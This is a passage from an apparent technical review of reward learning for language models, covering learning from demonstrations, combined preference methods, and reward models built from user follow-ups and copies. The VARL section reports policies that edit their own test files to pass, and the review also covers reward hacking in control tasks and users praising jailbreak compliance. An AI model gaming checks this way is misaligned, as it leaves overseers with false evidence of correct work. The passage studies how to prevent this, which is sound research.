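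The recovered rewards classified comments as toxic or not with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. New models trained on these rewards did about as well as the originals, or better, on toxicity tests. The recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the classifier that supplied the true reward. This helps with training but is a problem for an audit, because a faithful copy would have reproduced the classifier's mistakes, which an auditor would most want to find. Joselowitz and colleagues also report that different rewards can explain the same outputs, which is the basic ambiguity of IRL.

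The method also relies on preference pairs. Each training example pairs a non-toxic text from the trained model with a toxic one from the original model, both responding to the same prompt, and the loss pushes the reward for the first above the reward for the second. No person labelled the pairs, but to build them the researchers had to know that toxicity was the relevant difference. Someone auditing an unfamiliar chatbot would not know which difference to look for. If the trained model had also learned to flatter users, pairs chosen for toxicity might not reveal this.

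In a preliminary experiment, Joselowitz and colleagues used 500 short sentences that each described someone or something with a toxic or harmless adjective. The recovered reward's precision reached about 74% when the training data included toxic examples and 64% when it didn't. Adding more harmless examples to a fixed set of toxic ones lowered precision. Much of the information came from the toxic examples, and demonstrations alone rarely include bad examples.

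An auditor with access to both models' probabilities could skip the IRL step and use their log ratio, as in the formula for an expert's answers. But the ratio only gives each text a number, and the auditor still wouldn't know what that number stands for. A reward built from a few named features would be easier to interpret, but it might leave out the feature that matters.

### The models, the judges and the cost of demonstrations

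The five methods that start from demonstrations have similar gaps in their evidence. None of the policies had more than 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models leading companies deploy, and no people judged the trained policies' answers.

| Experiment | Who supplied the demonstrations | Largest policy (parameters) | How the policies were tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and van der Schaar | GPT-4 | 2 billion | GPT-4 and public reward models |
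| Zeng and colleagues | A summariser trained with RLHF, and a public dialogue dataset | 7 billion | GPT-4o and benchmarks |
| Wiliński and colleagues | GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 billion | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Cai and colleagues | GPT-5, an answer key, and poets | 7 billion | Known answers, and GPT-5 for poems |
| Fanconi and colleagues | People for GSM8K, mostly language models otherwise | 8 billion | Known answers |

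A larger policy could make these methods more or less useful. It may need less correction after SFT, because it copies demonstrations more accurately, and it may also be better at finding a discriminator's weak points. Encouragingly, RARO's advantage over the other methods on DeepMath grew from 4 points with the smallest policy to 8 with the largest. On Countdown, though, a 3-billion-parameter policy did worse than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, both with RARO and with a verifiable reward.

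AI judges are a particular problem when AI models also write the demonstrations. If GPT-5.1 and Gemini both favour headed sections and a warm closing line, a policy that picks up these habits will win comparisons whether or not its answers are more useful. Using a judge from a different company helps only if the two models' preferences differ. The mathematics results avoid this problem, but they come from tasks where a verifiable reward is available and works better.

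These experiments could use thousands of demonstrations because a stronger model can produce them cheaply. But a developer who can ask a stronger model for demonstrations can also ask it to label preference pairs. The developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to ask and would have to pay people, who usually need longer to write a good answer than to pick one. These people's demonstrations would also have to be better than what the policy already writes, or the discriminator would reward the policy for getting worse.

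Learning a reward gets more out of a small set of demonstrations. With 500 of GPT-5.1's answers, SFT alone reached a win rate of 57.9%, and PARED after SFT reached 65.5%. But SFT alone on all 4,000 answers reached 79.0%, so using more demonstrations helped more than adding PARED.

Only Sun and van der Schaar compared a reward learned from demonstrations with one learned from human preference pairs. The baselines in the other experiments were SFT, verifiable rewards, AI scores, or DPO on pairs made from the same demonstrations. Finding out which kind of data is better value for money would require paying the same people to spend equal time writing answers and comparing answers, then training a policy on each dataset. OpenAI did not run that experiment in 2020, and neither did any of these researchers.

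## Experiments that combine demonstrations with preferences or automatic checks

Many developers already have preference pairs or an automatic check and want to know what demonstrations would add.

### Demonstrations and preferences in games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained policies to play nine Atari games without access to the score. Each policy first learned to imitate an expert player. The researchers then fitted a reward model to comparisons of 1.7-second clips, much as Christiano and colleagues had done, and trained the policy on that reward. In most runs, a program with access to the true score, rather than a person, compared the clips.

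The combination beat imitation alone in at least seven of the nine games. Demonstrations made a large difference in four games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the policy made no progress from comparisons alone. A policy that starts by moving at random almost never earns a point in these two games, so most pairs show two equally useless clips. Demonstrations bring the policy to parts of the game where its clips differ in quality. Sun and van der Schaar make a similar point about Go, where winning is an unambiguous reward but random play almost never achieves it.

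Adding demonstrations also typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, not counting the time the expert had spent learning the games. At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume, labelling all 6,800 comparisons takes about nine hours, while the expert played each game for between 12 and 84 minutes.

In the racing game Enduro, demonstrations hurt performance. The expert averaged 641 points, while a policy trained only on comparisons reached about 1,600. Part of the training loss kept pushing the policy to copy the expert's moves. Phasing out this part of the loss improved results in Enduro but worsened them in Montezuma's Revenge, where the expert was much better than the policy.

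Poor demonstrations can still be useful if someone ranks them. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which cuts ranked demonstrations into short pieces and fits a reward with the Bradley-Terry loss, so that pieces from higher-ranked demonstrations score higher. A single ranked pair rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any unranked set of demonstrations.

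Suppose three simulated robots run 10, 20 and 30 metres, and someone ranks them in that order. A reward for distance explains the ranking and keeps rising beyond 30 metres, so training a policy on it encourages running further. Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would instead infer a reward under which the demonstrated runs were already close to the best possible. T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations, often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration in simulated robot tasks and Atari games.

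T-REX can outperform its demonstrators because it learns from ranked demonstrations, and a ranking is a set of preference labels. People don't always have to provide these labels. Brown and colleagues also learned good policies from a beginner's successive attempts, by assuming that later attempts were usually better.

### Fitting one reward to both kinds of data

InstructGPT's developers used demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and fitted the reward model only to comparisons. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, fit one reward to both kinds of data. They call the method AIHF, for "alignment with integrated human feedback". If $\pi_r$ is the policy that maximises a reward $r$ minus a KL penalty, they look for the $r$ that maximises

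$$w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi_r(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the one Zeng and colleagues used to learn from demonstrations alone, the second is the usual Bradley-Terry term, and $w$ sets the weight of the demonstrations. The review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also explains that dropping the demonstration term reduces the method to ordinary RLHF.

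Training alternates between improving the policy with reinforcement learning (RL) and updating the reward. The reward now has to separate the winner from the loser of each pair, as well as demonstrations from the policy's own answers.

Li and colleagues illustrate the advantage with two equally good responses, A and B. A hundred demonstrations are split evenly between them, while ten preference pairs happen to favour A by six to four. SFT produces a policy that gives A half the time. The reward model then scores A higher by ln 1.5, and RL with $\beta = 1$ raises A's share to 60%, which matches the ten noisy preference labels rather than the hundred demonstrations. AIHF, with each dataset weighted by its size, pools the counts and gives A 56 times out of 110, or 51%.

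Adding up the counts assumes that a demonstration and a label are equally reliable. If the labellers are careful and the demonstrators are not, the ten labels should count for more. Developers therefore still have to choose $w$, which the data do not determine.

The table compares AIHF with the usual methods. In the first two rows, a public reward model scored the answers of a 1-billion-parameter policy.

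| Test | Usual method | AIHF |
|---|---|---|
| Answer quality, 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs | 0.71 (RLHF) | 1.17 |
| Answer quality, 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 pairs | 0.90 (RLHF) | 1.19 |
| Average of six benchmarks, 7-billion-parameter policy | 63.2% (DPO) | 64.8% |
| Reward model's accuracy on RewardBench | 71.2% (Bradley-Terry) | 72.6% |

With 5,000 pairs, AIHF did better than RLHF with 10,000. But the "demonstrations" were responses that crowd workers had preferred in HH-RLHF. The result suggests that AIHF gets more out of labelled data, but it doesn't show that independent behaviour adds anything to the labels.

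The 7-billion-parameter experiment is a better test of that, because it used about 208,000 separate demonstrations from UltraChat and 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. AIHF beat DPO by only 1.6 points, on benchmarks that mostly measure knowledge and reasoning. A simpler method, which adds an SFT term to the DPO loss and fits no separate reward model, scored within half a point of AIHF. Most of the benefit therefore came from using both datasets together rather than from learning an explicit reward. The reward model's improvement on RewardBench came almost entirely from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 69% to 77%.

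### Adding demonstrations to an automatic check

An automatic check can establish that an answer is correct but not that it is well written. For example, a program can pass all its unit tests and still be unreadable. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use demonstrations to supply what the check misses. Their method, VARL, multiplies the check by a discriminator's score:

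$$R(x,y) = c(x,y) \times D(x,y).$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration. An answer that fails gets a reward of 0, however closely it resembles a human demonstration. An answer that passes gets a reward between 0 and 1, so it always scores higher than one that fails.

The average reward is the policy's pass rate multiplied by the average discriminator score of the answers that pass. Damani and colleagues use the probability $D$ as the score because scores must be positive for this to work. With the log-odds of $D$ instead, a correct answer that looked machine-written would earn a negative reward, and the policy would do better by failing, which earns zero.

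Even when the scores are multiplied, a policy can still gain by giving up some accuracy for a more human style. A policy that passes 60% of the time with an average score of 0.5 earns 0.30, while one that passes 80% of the time with an average score of 0.3 earns 0.24.

The discriminator trains only on answers that pass, since failed answers get no reward anyway. It therefore has to learn differences other than mistakes. The developer can also restrict the discriminator's input, for instance by removing the policy's reasoning so that only the finished program remains.

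| Task | Demonstrations | Check | Result with VARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in Python programs | Fixes written by people | Unit tests | Accuracy rose from 50% to 65% |
| Writing stories | Popular stories from Reddit | An AI judge prefers the story to a human one | Win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22% |
| Solving number puzzles | Solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini | A test file that the policy can edit | True accuracy rose from 20% to 60% |

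In the bug-fixing task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on about 22,000 faulty programs. RL with the unit tests alone reached about the same accuracy as VARL, but the policy learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. The policy trained with VARL made edits about as small as people's. A developer could also have penalised large edits directly, but with a discriminator nobody has to specify the desired property in advance.

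When Damani and colleagues removed the unit tests and trained on the discriminator's score alone, the edits stayed small but accuracy did not improve. The size of an edit is visible in the demonstrations, but what makes a fix correct is much harder to infer from them.

The model trained with VARL might have learned more from a better discriminator. VARL's discriminator reads one program at a time and scores it without reasoning. When Cai and colleagues restricted RARO's critic in either of these ways, RARO lost most or all of its advantage over SFT.

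The story experiment has no objective check. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged the stories during training, and GPT-5.5 judged them at the end. The experiment therefore tests whether demonstrations can stop a policy from over-optimising for an AI judge's taste. RL with the judge alone won slightly more comparisons than VARL, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% had overwritten prose. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human ones, but its 22% win rate was still far below the 50% that would mean parity.

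The discriminator in this experiment took summaries of each story's plot, style and tone as input. When it was given the full stories instead, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down during training.

### When the check itself is flawed

In the number puzzles, the policy had to combine three or four integers to reach a target, and return a solution file together with an unchanged test file. It could cheat by editing the tests. When trained by RL with these tests alone, the policy soon abandoned the arithmetic and cheated. With a KL penalty added, the cheating rate stayed above 96% at every penalty strength tried. With VARL, the cheating rate was 1%, and accuracy nearly matched that of a policy trained with tests it could not edit.

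Multiplying the discriminator's score by the test result, instead of adding the two, can change which behaviour is rewarded more. Suppose honest attempts pass 20% of the time and the discriminator scores them 0.5, while attempts that edit the tests always pass but score 0.02. Multiplying gives honest attempts an average reward of 0.10 and cheating 0.02. Adding gives 0.70 and 1.02, so cheating gets the higher reward. Damani and colleagues found that adding worked much worse than multiplying on the puzzles, although the choice made little difference to bug fixing.

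VARL depends on demonstrators who mostly don't cheat. About 10% of the demonstrations in this experiment contained cheating. A perfect discriminator penalises cheating only when it is more common in the policy's answers than in the demonstrations, so in theory the policy's cheating rate should have settled nearer 10% than 1%. VARL probably won't remove cheating that is common in the demonstrations.

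Preference pairs can also repair a flawed reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a hand-written reward. For example, a reward for average traffic speed might lead cars to block the motorway's on-ramps. The method trains a policy on this reward, asks people to compare its behaviour with that of a safer reference policy, and learns a correction to add to the original reward. The loss keeps the correction close to zero where the original reward ranks behaviours as people do. Where the rankings differ, the loss favours lowering the reward of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one.

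On control tasks designed to invite reward hacking, this approach needed substantially fewer preference pairs than learning a reward from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test language models. VARL's experiments had no baseline that combined the automatic check with a reward model trained on preference pairs. It therefore remains unclear whether demonstrations or preference pairs better supplement an automatic check.

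### Spending one budget on demonstrations or pairs

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) made the closest comparison at equal cost in *Balancing the Budget*. They trained more than 1,000 models on budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples, varying the split between demonstrations and preference pairs. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics. They used the demonstrations for SFT and the pairs for DPO or a similar method.

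With fewer than 1,000 examples, spending the whole budget on demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, a mix with a larger share of preference pairs usually did better. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations. In mathematics, though, the best mix was modestly better than demonstrations alone.

Training without demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The untrained model often answered with a single word or phrase, and DPO's penalty for departing from the reference model made it harder for the model to learn to reason in steps. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations fixed this and improved performance on such tasks by 15–20%.

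These results count examples, but the two kinds of example can differ in price.

| Who produces the data | Cost per demonstration | Cost per preference label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $0.0023 | $0.0011 |
| People | $0.50–1.00 | $0.67 |

At the human prices, $10,000 buys 10,000 to 20,000 demonstrations, or about 15,000 labels. Raghavendra and colleagues took these two prices from separate earlier studies, so we can't tell from them what the same people would charge for both jobs. An expert's answer to a medical or legal question would probably cost far more than a dollar. When the researchers varied the relative prices, buying some demonstrations first and then mostly pairs was still the best strategy in most cases.

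The study compares SFT with DPO without fitting a reward model to either kind of data, so it doesn't settle whether a reward learned from demonstrations could replace one learned from pairs. SFT also may not be the best use of demonstrations. PARED's comparison with DPO doesn't answer this question either, since both methods used the same demonstrations.

The missing experiment would train four policies from the same starting model: one with SFT on demonstrations, one with a reward learned from those demonstrations, one with a reward learned from pairs, and one with a reward learned from both. The datasets would have to cost the same, and people who had supplied none of the data would judge the results on tasks with no answer key. The budget should also cover new labels collected during training, which a reward model trained on pairs needs and a discriminator does not.

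## Reward models built from recorded user conversations and clicks

Labels and expert answers cost money, but users have already written millions of replies to chatbots' answers for free. Someone who types "I asked for Python, not C++" has given unsolicited feedback on the previous answer.

Much of the research on these replies uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. WildChat's creators gave people free access to the models in exchange for their conversation logs (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*).

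### Turning follow-up messages into scores

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on WildChat without collecting any preference pairs. They first had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, classify a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages. It labelled 82% as neutral about the previous answer, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The researchers then read some of the neutral messages themselves and found that 86% of those were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

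They then built a dataset in five steps.

1. They kept conversations in English and Chinese, and removed requests that needed images or tools, very short messages and very long conversations.
2. For each follow-up, gpt-oss-120b placed the user's reaction on a five-step scale: explicit rejection, pointing out an error, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction.
3. Some neutral cases became positive. This happened if the user had expressed approval within two turns, in a message on a similar subject. The step added 12,310 positive cases.
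4. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b look for such complaints and corrected 572 labels.
5. They discarded the remaining neutral cases, which left about 186,000.

Each case consists of a conversation, an answer and a label $y$ from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). The reward model learns to answer three yes-or-no questions about each case $x$: whether the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its loss adds up the errors on all three:

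$$-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\,\log P(y>k \mid x) + \mathbb{1}(y\le k)\,\log\big(1-P(y>k \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is an ordinal loss, meaning that it uses the order of the labels without assuming that the steps between them are equally large. The score does treat them as equal, because it is the expected label:

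$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y>k \mid x).$$

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 to the three questions, the answer scores 2.6. If the true label is 3, the loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.6 − ln 0.9, or about 0.72.

Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, which have no natural zero, WildReward's scores run from 1 to 4 for every prompt, so a developer could set one threshold and reject any answer below it. On 948 held-out cases, WildReward separated well-received answers from badly received ones much better than reward models trained on preference pairs did. The test gave WildReward an advantage, because the test labels were produced in a similar way to its training labels.

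A drawback of the fixed scale is that a low score may reflect a hard prompt rather than a bad answer to it. WildChat's users rarely saw two answers to the same prompt, so the model has to learn from reactions to different prompts. People who ask for a difficult proof probably complain more often than people who ask for a birthday greeting.

### How WildReward compares with models trained on pairs

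Peng and colleagues tested WildReward on the usual reward-model benchmarks. The table compares its 8-billion-parameter version with some models trained on preference pairs. RM-Bench Hard contains the pairs in which the worse answer has the more appealing style.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench Hard | PPE, correct answers | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildReward, 8 billion | 86.0% | 69.7% | 65.6% | 66.0% |
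| Athene, 8 billion | 84.8% | 51.4% | 62.0% | 70.1% |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 90.2% | 62.8% | 63.0% | 64.3% |
| Skywork-Reward, 27 billion | 94.3% | 42.1% | 61.9% | 66.5% |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 95.1% | 54.0% | 64.4% | 70.2% |

On RewardBench, WildReward scored well below the best older models, which reached 93–95%, but it outscored all eight models it was compared with on RM-Bench Hard. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about answers that are long but wrong, so a reward model trained on this data learns not to give higher scores for style.

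However, all eight models compared with WildReward date from 2024. Peng and colleagues cite the newer Skywork series, which was trained on checked preference pairs, but left it out of the comparison. One model in that series scored 87% on RM-Bench Hard. WildReward's result shows that training on users' follow-up messages can make a reward model rely less on style, but training on better preference pairs has done so more successfully.

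The AI model gpt-oss-120b also assigned nearly all of WildReward's labels, so the reward model may reflect some of gpt-oss-120b's judgments as well as the users'. Peng and colleagues instructed gpt-oss-120b to rely on strong evidence in the user's message. If the message was unclear, however, it could assess the answer's quality and label a good answer as positive engagement or a poor one as explicit rejection.

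Judging by the counts, this may have happened often. The third step added 12,310 positive cases, an increase of 29%, which implies a final total of about 55,000, or 29% of the dataset. In the first sample, where gpt-oss-120b had no such option, only about one in 18 of the non-neutral messages was positive. Peng and colleagues checked 100 of the final cases and found little noise, but they don't say how many labels were based on the user's words alone.

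Recorded user data has the advantage of coming from more people than contractors' labels do. When Peng and colleagues trained reward models on datasets of equal size, the datasets with ten times as many users produced better models.

They also used WildReward to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. The policy generated eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, WildReward scored them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The policy's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, one of the 2024 models, scored the answers. The gap was larger on Arena-Hard, where the policy scored 63.5 with WildReward and 57.7 with ArmoRM. A stronger pair-trained reward model might have closed that gap.

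### Complaints about justified refusals

The 572 corrected labels made up 0.3% of the dataset but had a large effect. Peng and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter version without some of the steps and tested it on two kinds of prompt from RM-Bench.

| Training data | Harmful request: prefers the refusal | Harmless request: prefers the helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90.4% | 72.0% |
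| Without the 572 corrected refusals | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without the 12,310 added positive cases | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without the corrections, the reward model learned from annoyed users that refusing is bad. The corrections fixed this but made the model reject many helpful answers to harmless requests. The two accuracies average 81% with the corrections and 63% without them, so the corrections were worthwhile on this test. They might not be for a chatbot that rarely receives harmful requests.

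The 572 labels can have such a large effect because refusals are rare. Liu and colleagues found refusals in fewer than 1% of WildChat responses, so these labels may be a large share of the data on refusals.

Praise can also be a misleading sign of quality. Liu and colleagues found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average, both in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection of conversations from Arena. In LMSYS, many of these prompts were jailbreaks, and users were praising the model for complying. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward compliance with jailbreaks.

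These users judged the answers accurately by their own standards, but they wanted something the developer doesn't want the model to provide. Collecting more data from them wouldn't change that. Someone has to decide which users' wishes count, as Anthropic did when it reversed the choices of its red-teamers.

### Rewriting answers that users complained about

A user's complaint often explains how to fix an answer, but a score from 1 to 4 doesn't. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that Meta's researchers developed to use more of this information, together called reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI).

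In the first method, the policy rewrites an answer using the user's follow-up. The rewrite and the original form a preference pair for DPO, with the rewrite preferred. In the second, a language model summarises each user's past conversations in a short profile, which might note a preference for statistics and formal language. The policy writes 64 answers to a request, a reward model scores them using the profile, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair.

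The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on WildChat. OpenAI's o3 then compared the Llama model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones and estimated which the user would prefer.

| Training | Win rate against ChatGPT's original answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| New answers written without the follow-up | 46.3% |
| Rewrites that use the follow-up | 52.0% |
| Answers ranked without a user profile | 47.9% |
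| Answers ranked with a user profile | 51.3% |

Both methods helped, but most of the gain came without users' feedback. Training on new answers written from scratch raised the win rate by 14 points, and using the follow-ups added another six. In a separate test, ten people preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama model 73% and 74% of the time, but they did not compare the RLHI models with the versions trained without users' feedback.

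RLHI learns from users' follow-ups, but it also depends on a reward model trained on preference pairs. Jin and colleagues used Athene, one of the models in the WildReward comparison, to rank answers and to discard rewrites that scored lower than the originals. With this filter and another for quality, the rewriting method improved results by 23.4 points on their own user-based test and 17.7 on standard benchmarks. Without filtering, the gains were 2.5 and 3.3 points.

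Another weakness is that the users were complaining about answers that Jin and colleagues later replaced. To avoid training on GPT's text, they had Llama write new answers to fit into the recorded conversations. A user who objected to a missing example in ChatGPT's answer may not have objected to Llama's.

Liu and colleagues found that learning from the content of complaints can make a model worse. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to WildChat prompts and used SFT to train two 7-billion-parameter models on these answers. The table gives one model's results, for a Mistral model, on two tests. MT-Bench consists of short questions, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users.

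| Training answers | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers to random prompts | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers to prompts that led to complaints | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Answers that address the complaint | 6.32 | 31.8 |

The other model also improved on MT-Bench and got worse on WildBench when its training answers addressed the complaints. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on these answers teaches a model to guess at wishes the user hasn't stated, which makes its responses worse when the request is already clear.

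Finding the complaints is also hard. Liu and colleagues labelled the messages in 109 conversations by hand and had GPT-4o-mini classify the same messages as positive, negative or neither. With their best instructions, GPT-4o-mini matched the human labels only 55% of the time.

Researchers disagree about how common feedback is. Jin and colleagues' figures imply that 36% of follow-ups in WildChat retried a request with some feedback, twice the share that Peng and colleagues counted as negative. In Liu and colleagues' small sample of WildChat, 30 of 34 conversations had feedback in the user's second message. The differences probably depend largely on whether researchers count messages like "make it shorter" as complaints or new requests.

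### Whether AI judges miss the improvements

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that user feedback improves answers in ways that AI judges overlook, disputing the view that it is a poor signal.

To show this, they planted errors in OpenAI o3's answers to 500 hard prompts. For example, they removed the condition from a database command, so that it would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. They then had a model revise each answer, either with or without a simulated user's explanation of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash removed the error 96% of the time with the explanation and 86% without it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 78% and 43%.

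They next looked only at cases where Gemini 3 Flash had removed the error with feedback but not without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the corrected answer in just 55% of these. In the rest, it preferred the faulty answer or called a tie. For Qwen's revisions, it preferred the corrected answer 81% of the time, probably because the errors Qwen couldn't fix without feedback were easier for it to see. A judge tends to overlook the same mistakes that a similar model fails to fix without feedback.

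Feedback also improved revisions in real conversations, raising the share of complaints resolved from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. This evidence is weaker, because an AI model judged whether each complaint had been resolved, and its verdicts agreed with a human annotator's only slightly better than chance. (Cohen's kappa was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.) The check also favours revisions made with access to the user's words, because it measures whether they did what the user wanted.

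Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models on the feedback. They also did not have people choose between the two revisions, because annotators found the answers too long and specialised to compare. Their study shows that feedback contains information that AI judges can miss, but it does not show that training on this feedback produces a better policy.

If they are right, filters like the one in RLHI may discard some of the most useful rewrites, because a reward model that can't detect an error has no basis for scoring the corrected answer higher.

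Feedback can also be valid for only one person. Before their test on real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini remove complaints that wouldn't apply to everyone asking the same question, which left only 48% of them. In their example of a complaint to remove, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. That doesn't make the first recipe a bad answer, and a model trained to "correct" it would give vegan recipes to people who hadn't asked for them. Liu and colleagues did not filter complaints this way, which might partly explain their poor results on WildBench.

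Irrelevant follow-ups may be less of a problem. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a policy on users' follow-up messages by self-distillation, in which the policy acts as its own teacher. When the next message was unrelated to the answer, such as a request to multiply 27 by 4, the method barely changed the policy.

### Learning from copies and clicks

Many users never comment on an answer, but they may copy it, share it or click on a link. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, a method for learning from such actions that deals with two problems.

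One problem is that the data contain no clear negative labels. If we assume that people copy only answers they like, a copy is a positive label. But if a user doesn't copy an answer, it may have been bad, or the user may have read it and been satisfied.

Copying is also subject to selection bias, because people copy some kinds of answer more often than others. Suppose users are satisfied with 60% of factual answers and 60% of casual chat responses, but copy 50% of the factual answers that satisfy them and only 5% of the chat responses that do. If they copy nothing else, they copy 30% of all factual answers and 3% of all chat responses. A reward model that treated every uncopied response as bad would rate the factual answers ten times as highly, although users are equally satisfied with both.

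Among responses that users didn't copy, 43% (0.30/0.70) of factual answers and 59% (0.57/0.97) of chat responses were satisfactory. A developer therefore can't correct the data by assuming that the same share of uncopied responses was good in every setting.

This bias matters most when it affects answers to the same prompt, since a policy in training chooses among those. Suppose a table satisfies 60% of users and half of those satisfied copy it, while a clear explanation satisfies 90% and a tenth of those satisfied copy it. Users would then copy the table 30% of the time and the explanation 9% of the time, so a policy rewarded for copies would learn to write tables.

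ImplicitRM estimates two probabilities for each response: $s$, that the user is satisfied, and $a$, that the user is inclined to act. It assumes that a copy happens only when both are true, so the chance of a copy is $s \times a$. There are four groups, depending on whether the user is satisfied and whether the user is inclined to act. The last two columns show how likely each group is when there is no copy, using the numbers above.

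| Group | Copies the response? | Factual answer, no copy | Chat, no copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and active | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Satisfied and passive | No | 43% | 59% |
| Dissatisfied and active | No | 29% | 2% |
| Dissatisfied and passive | No | 29% | 39% |

The reward model is the part that estimates $s$. It learns from a weighted loss,

$$-w\log s - (1-w)\log(1-s),$$

where $w$ is the estimated probability that the user was satisfied, given what they did. If the user copied the response, $w$ is 1. Otherwise it is

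$$w = \frac{s(1-a)}{1-sa}.$$

A matching loss trains the estimate of $a$. Training alternates between calculating the weights from the current estimates and using those weights to improve the estimates.

Wang and colleagues prove that this loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss a developer would get from users' true opinions. But they assume that the probabilities of the four groups are correct, which the data can't guarantee. A developer can learn only the product $s \times a$ from recorded copies. A copy rate of 30% is equally consistent with 60% satisfaction and a 50% chance of acting, 50% satisfaction and a 60% chance, or 100% satisfaction and a 30% chance.

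The training procedure does not resolve this. If the estimates of $s$ and $a$ have the right product, the average weight is

$$sa \times 1 + (1-sa) \times \frac{s(1-a)}{1-sa} = s.$$

The weights therefore confirm whatever value of $s$ the model started with. The formulas are also symmetric in $s$ and $a$, so they don't determine which of the two represents satisfaction. In practice, the starting values and the network's design will influence which one does.

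A developer could settle the matter by asking a random sample of users who hadn't copied a response whether they liked it. If they all replied honestly, 43% of those who got factual answers would say yes, which would determine both $s$ and $a$. The survey would bring back some of the labelling that implicit feedback was meant to avoid, but it might not need many labels.

### What the ImplicitRM experiments tested

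Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on three datasets with ratings, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, rather than on real copies or clicks. They divided the responses into good and bad, then hid the labels of all the bad responses and a random share of the good ones. The table shows how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained.

| Dataset | Hidden labels all treated as bad | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
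|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 12% | 28% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 48% | 52% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 75% | 79% |

The naive method, treating missing feedback as disapproval, clearly works badly. ImplicitRM did slightly better than the best alternatives, and its advantage over the naive method was largest when few of the good responses had visible labels.

The simulation left out the uneven copying that ImplicitRM is supposed to correct. Every good response had the same chance of keeping its label, whatever the prompt, as if satisfied users copied jokes as often as code. The results therefore support the method's treatment of missing negatives, but provide little evidence on how it handles selection bias. The researchers also built ImplicitRM on the reward model FsfairX by default, which could have helped it recognise good answers. It still beat the naive method by a wide margin when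 they used ordinary language models instead.

They then trained policies with the learned rewards. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave safe responses to 93% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, compared with 91% for the best rival method and 84% for the naive method. In this experiment, a "copy" stood for a harmless response. Real users who ask for harmful instructions would be more likely to copy harmful responses, so actual copies could have trained the policy to give harmful responses instead.

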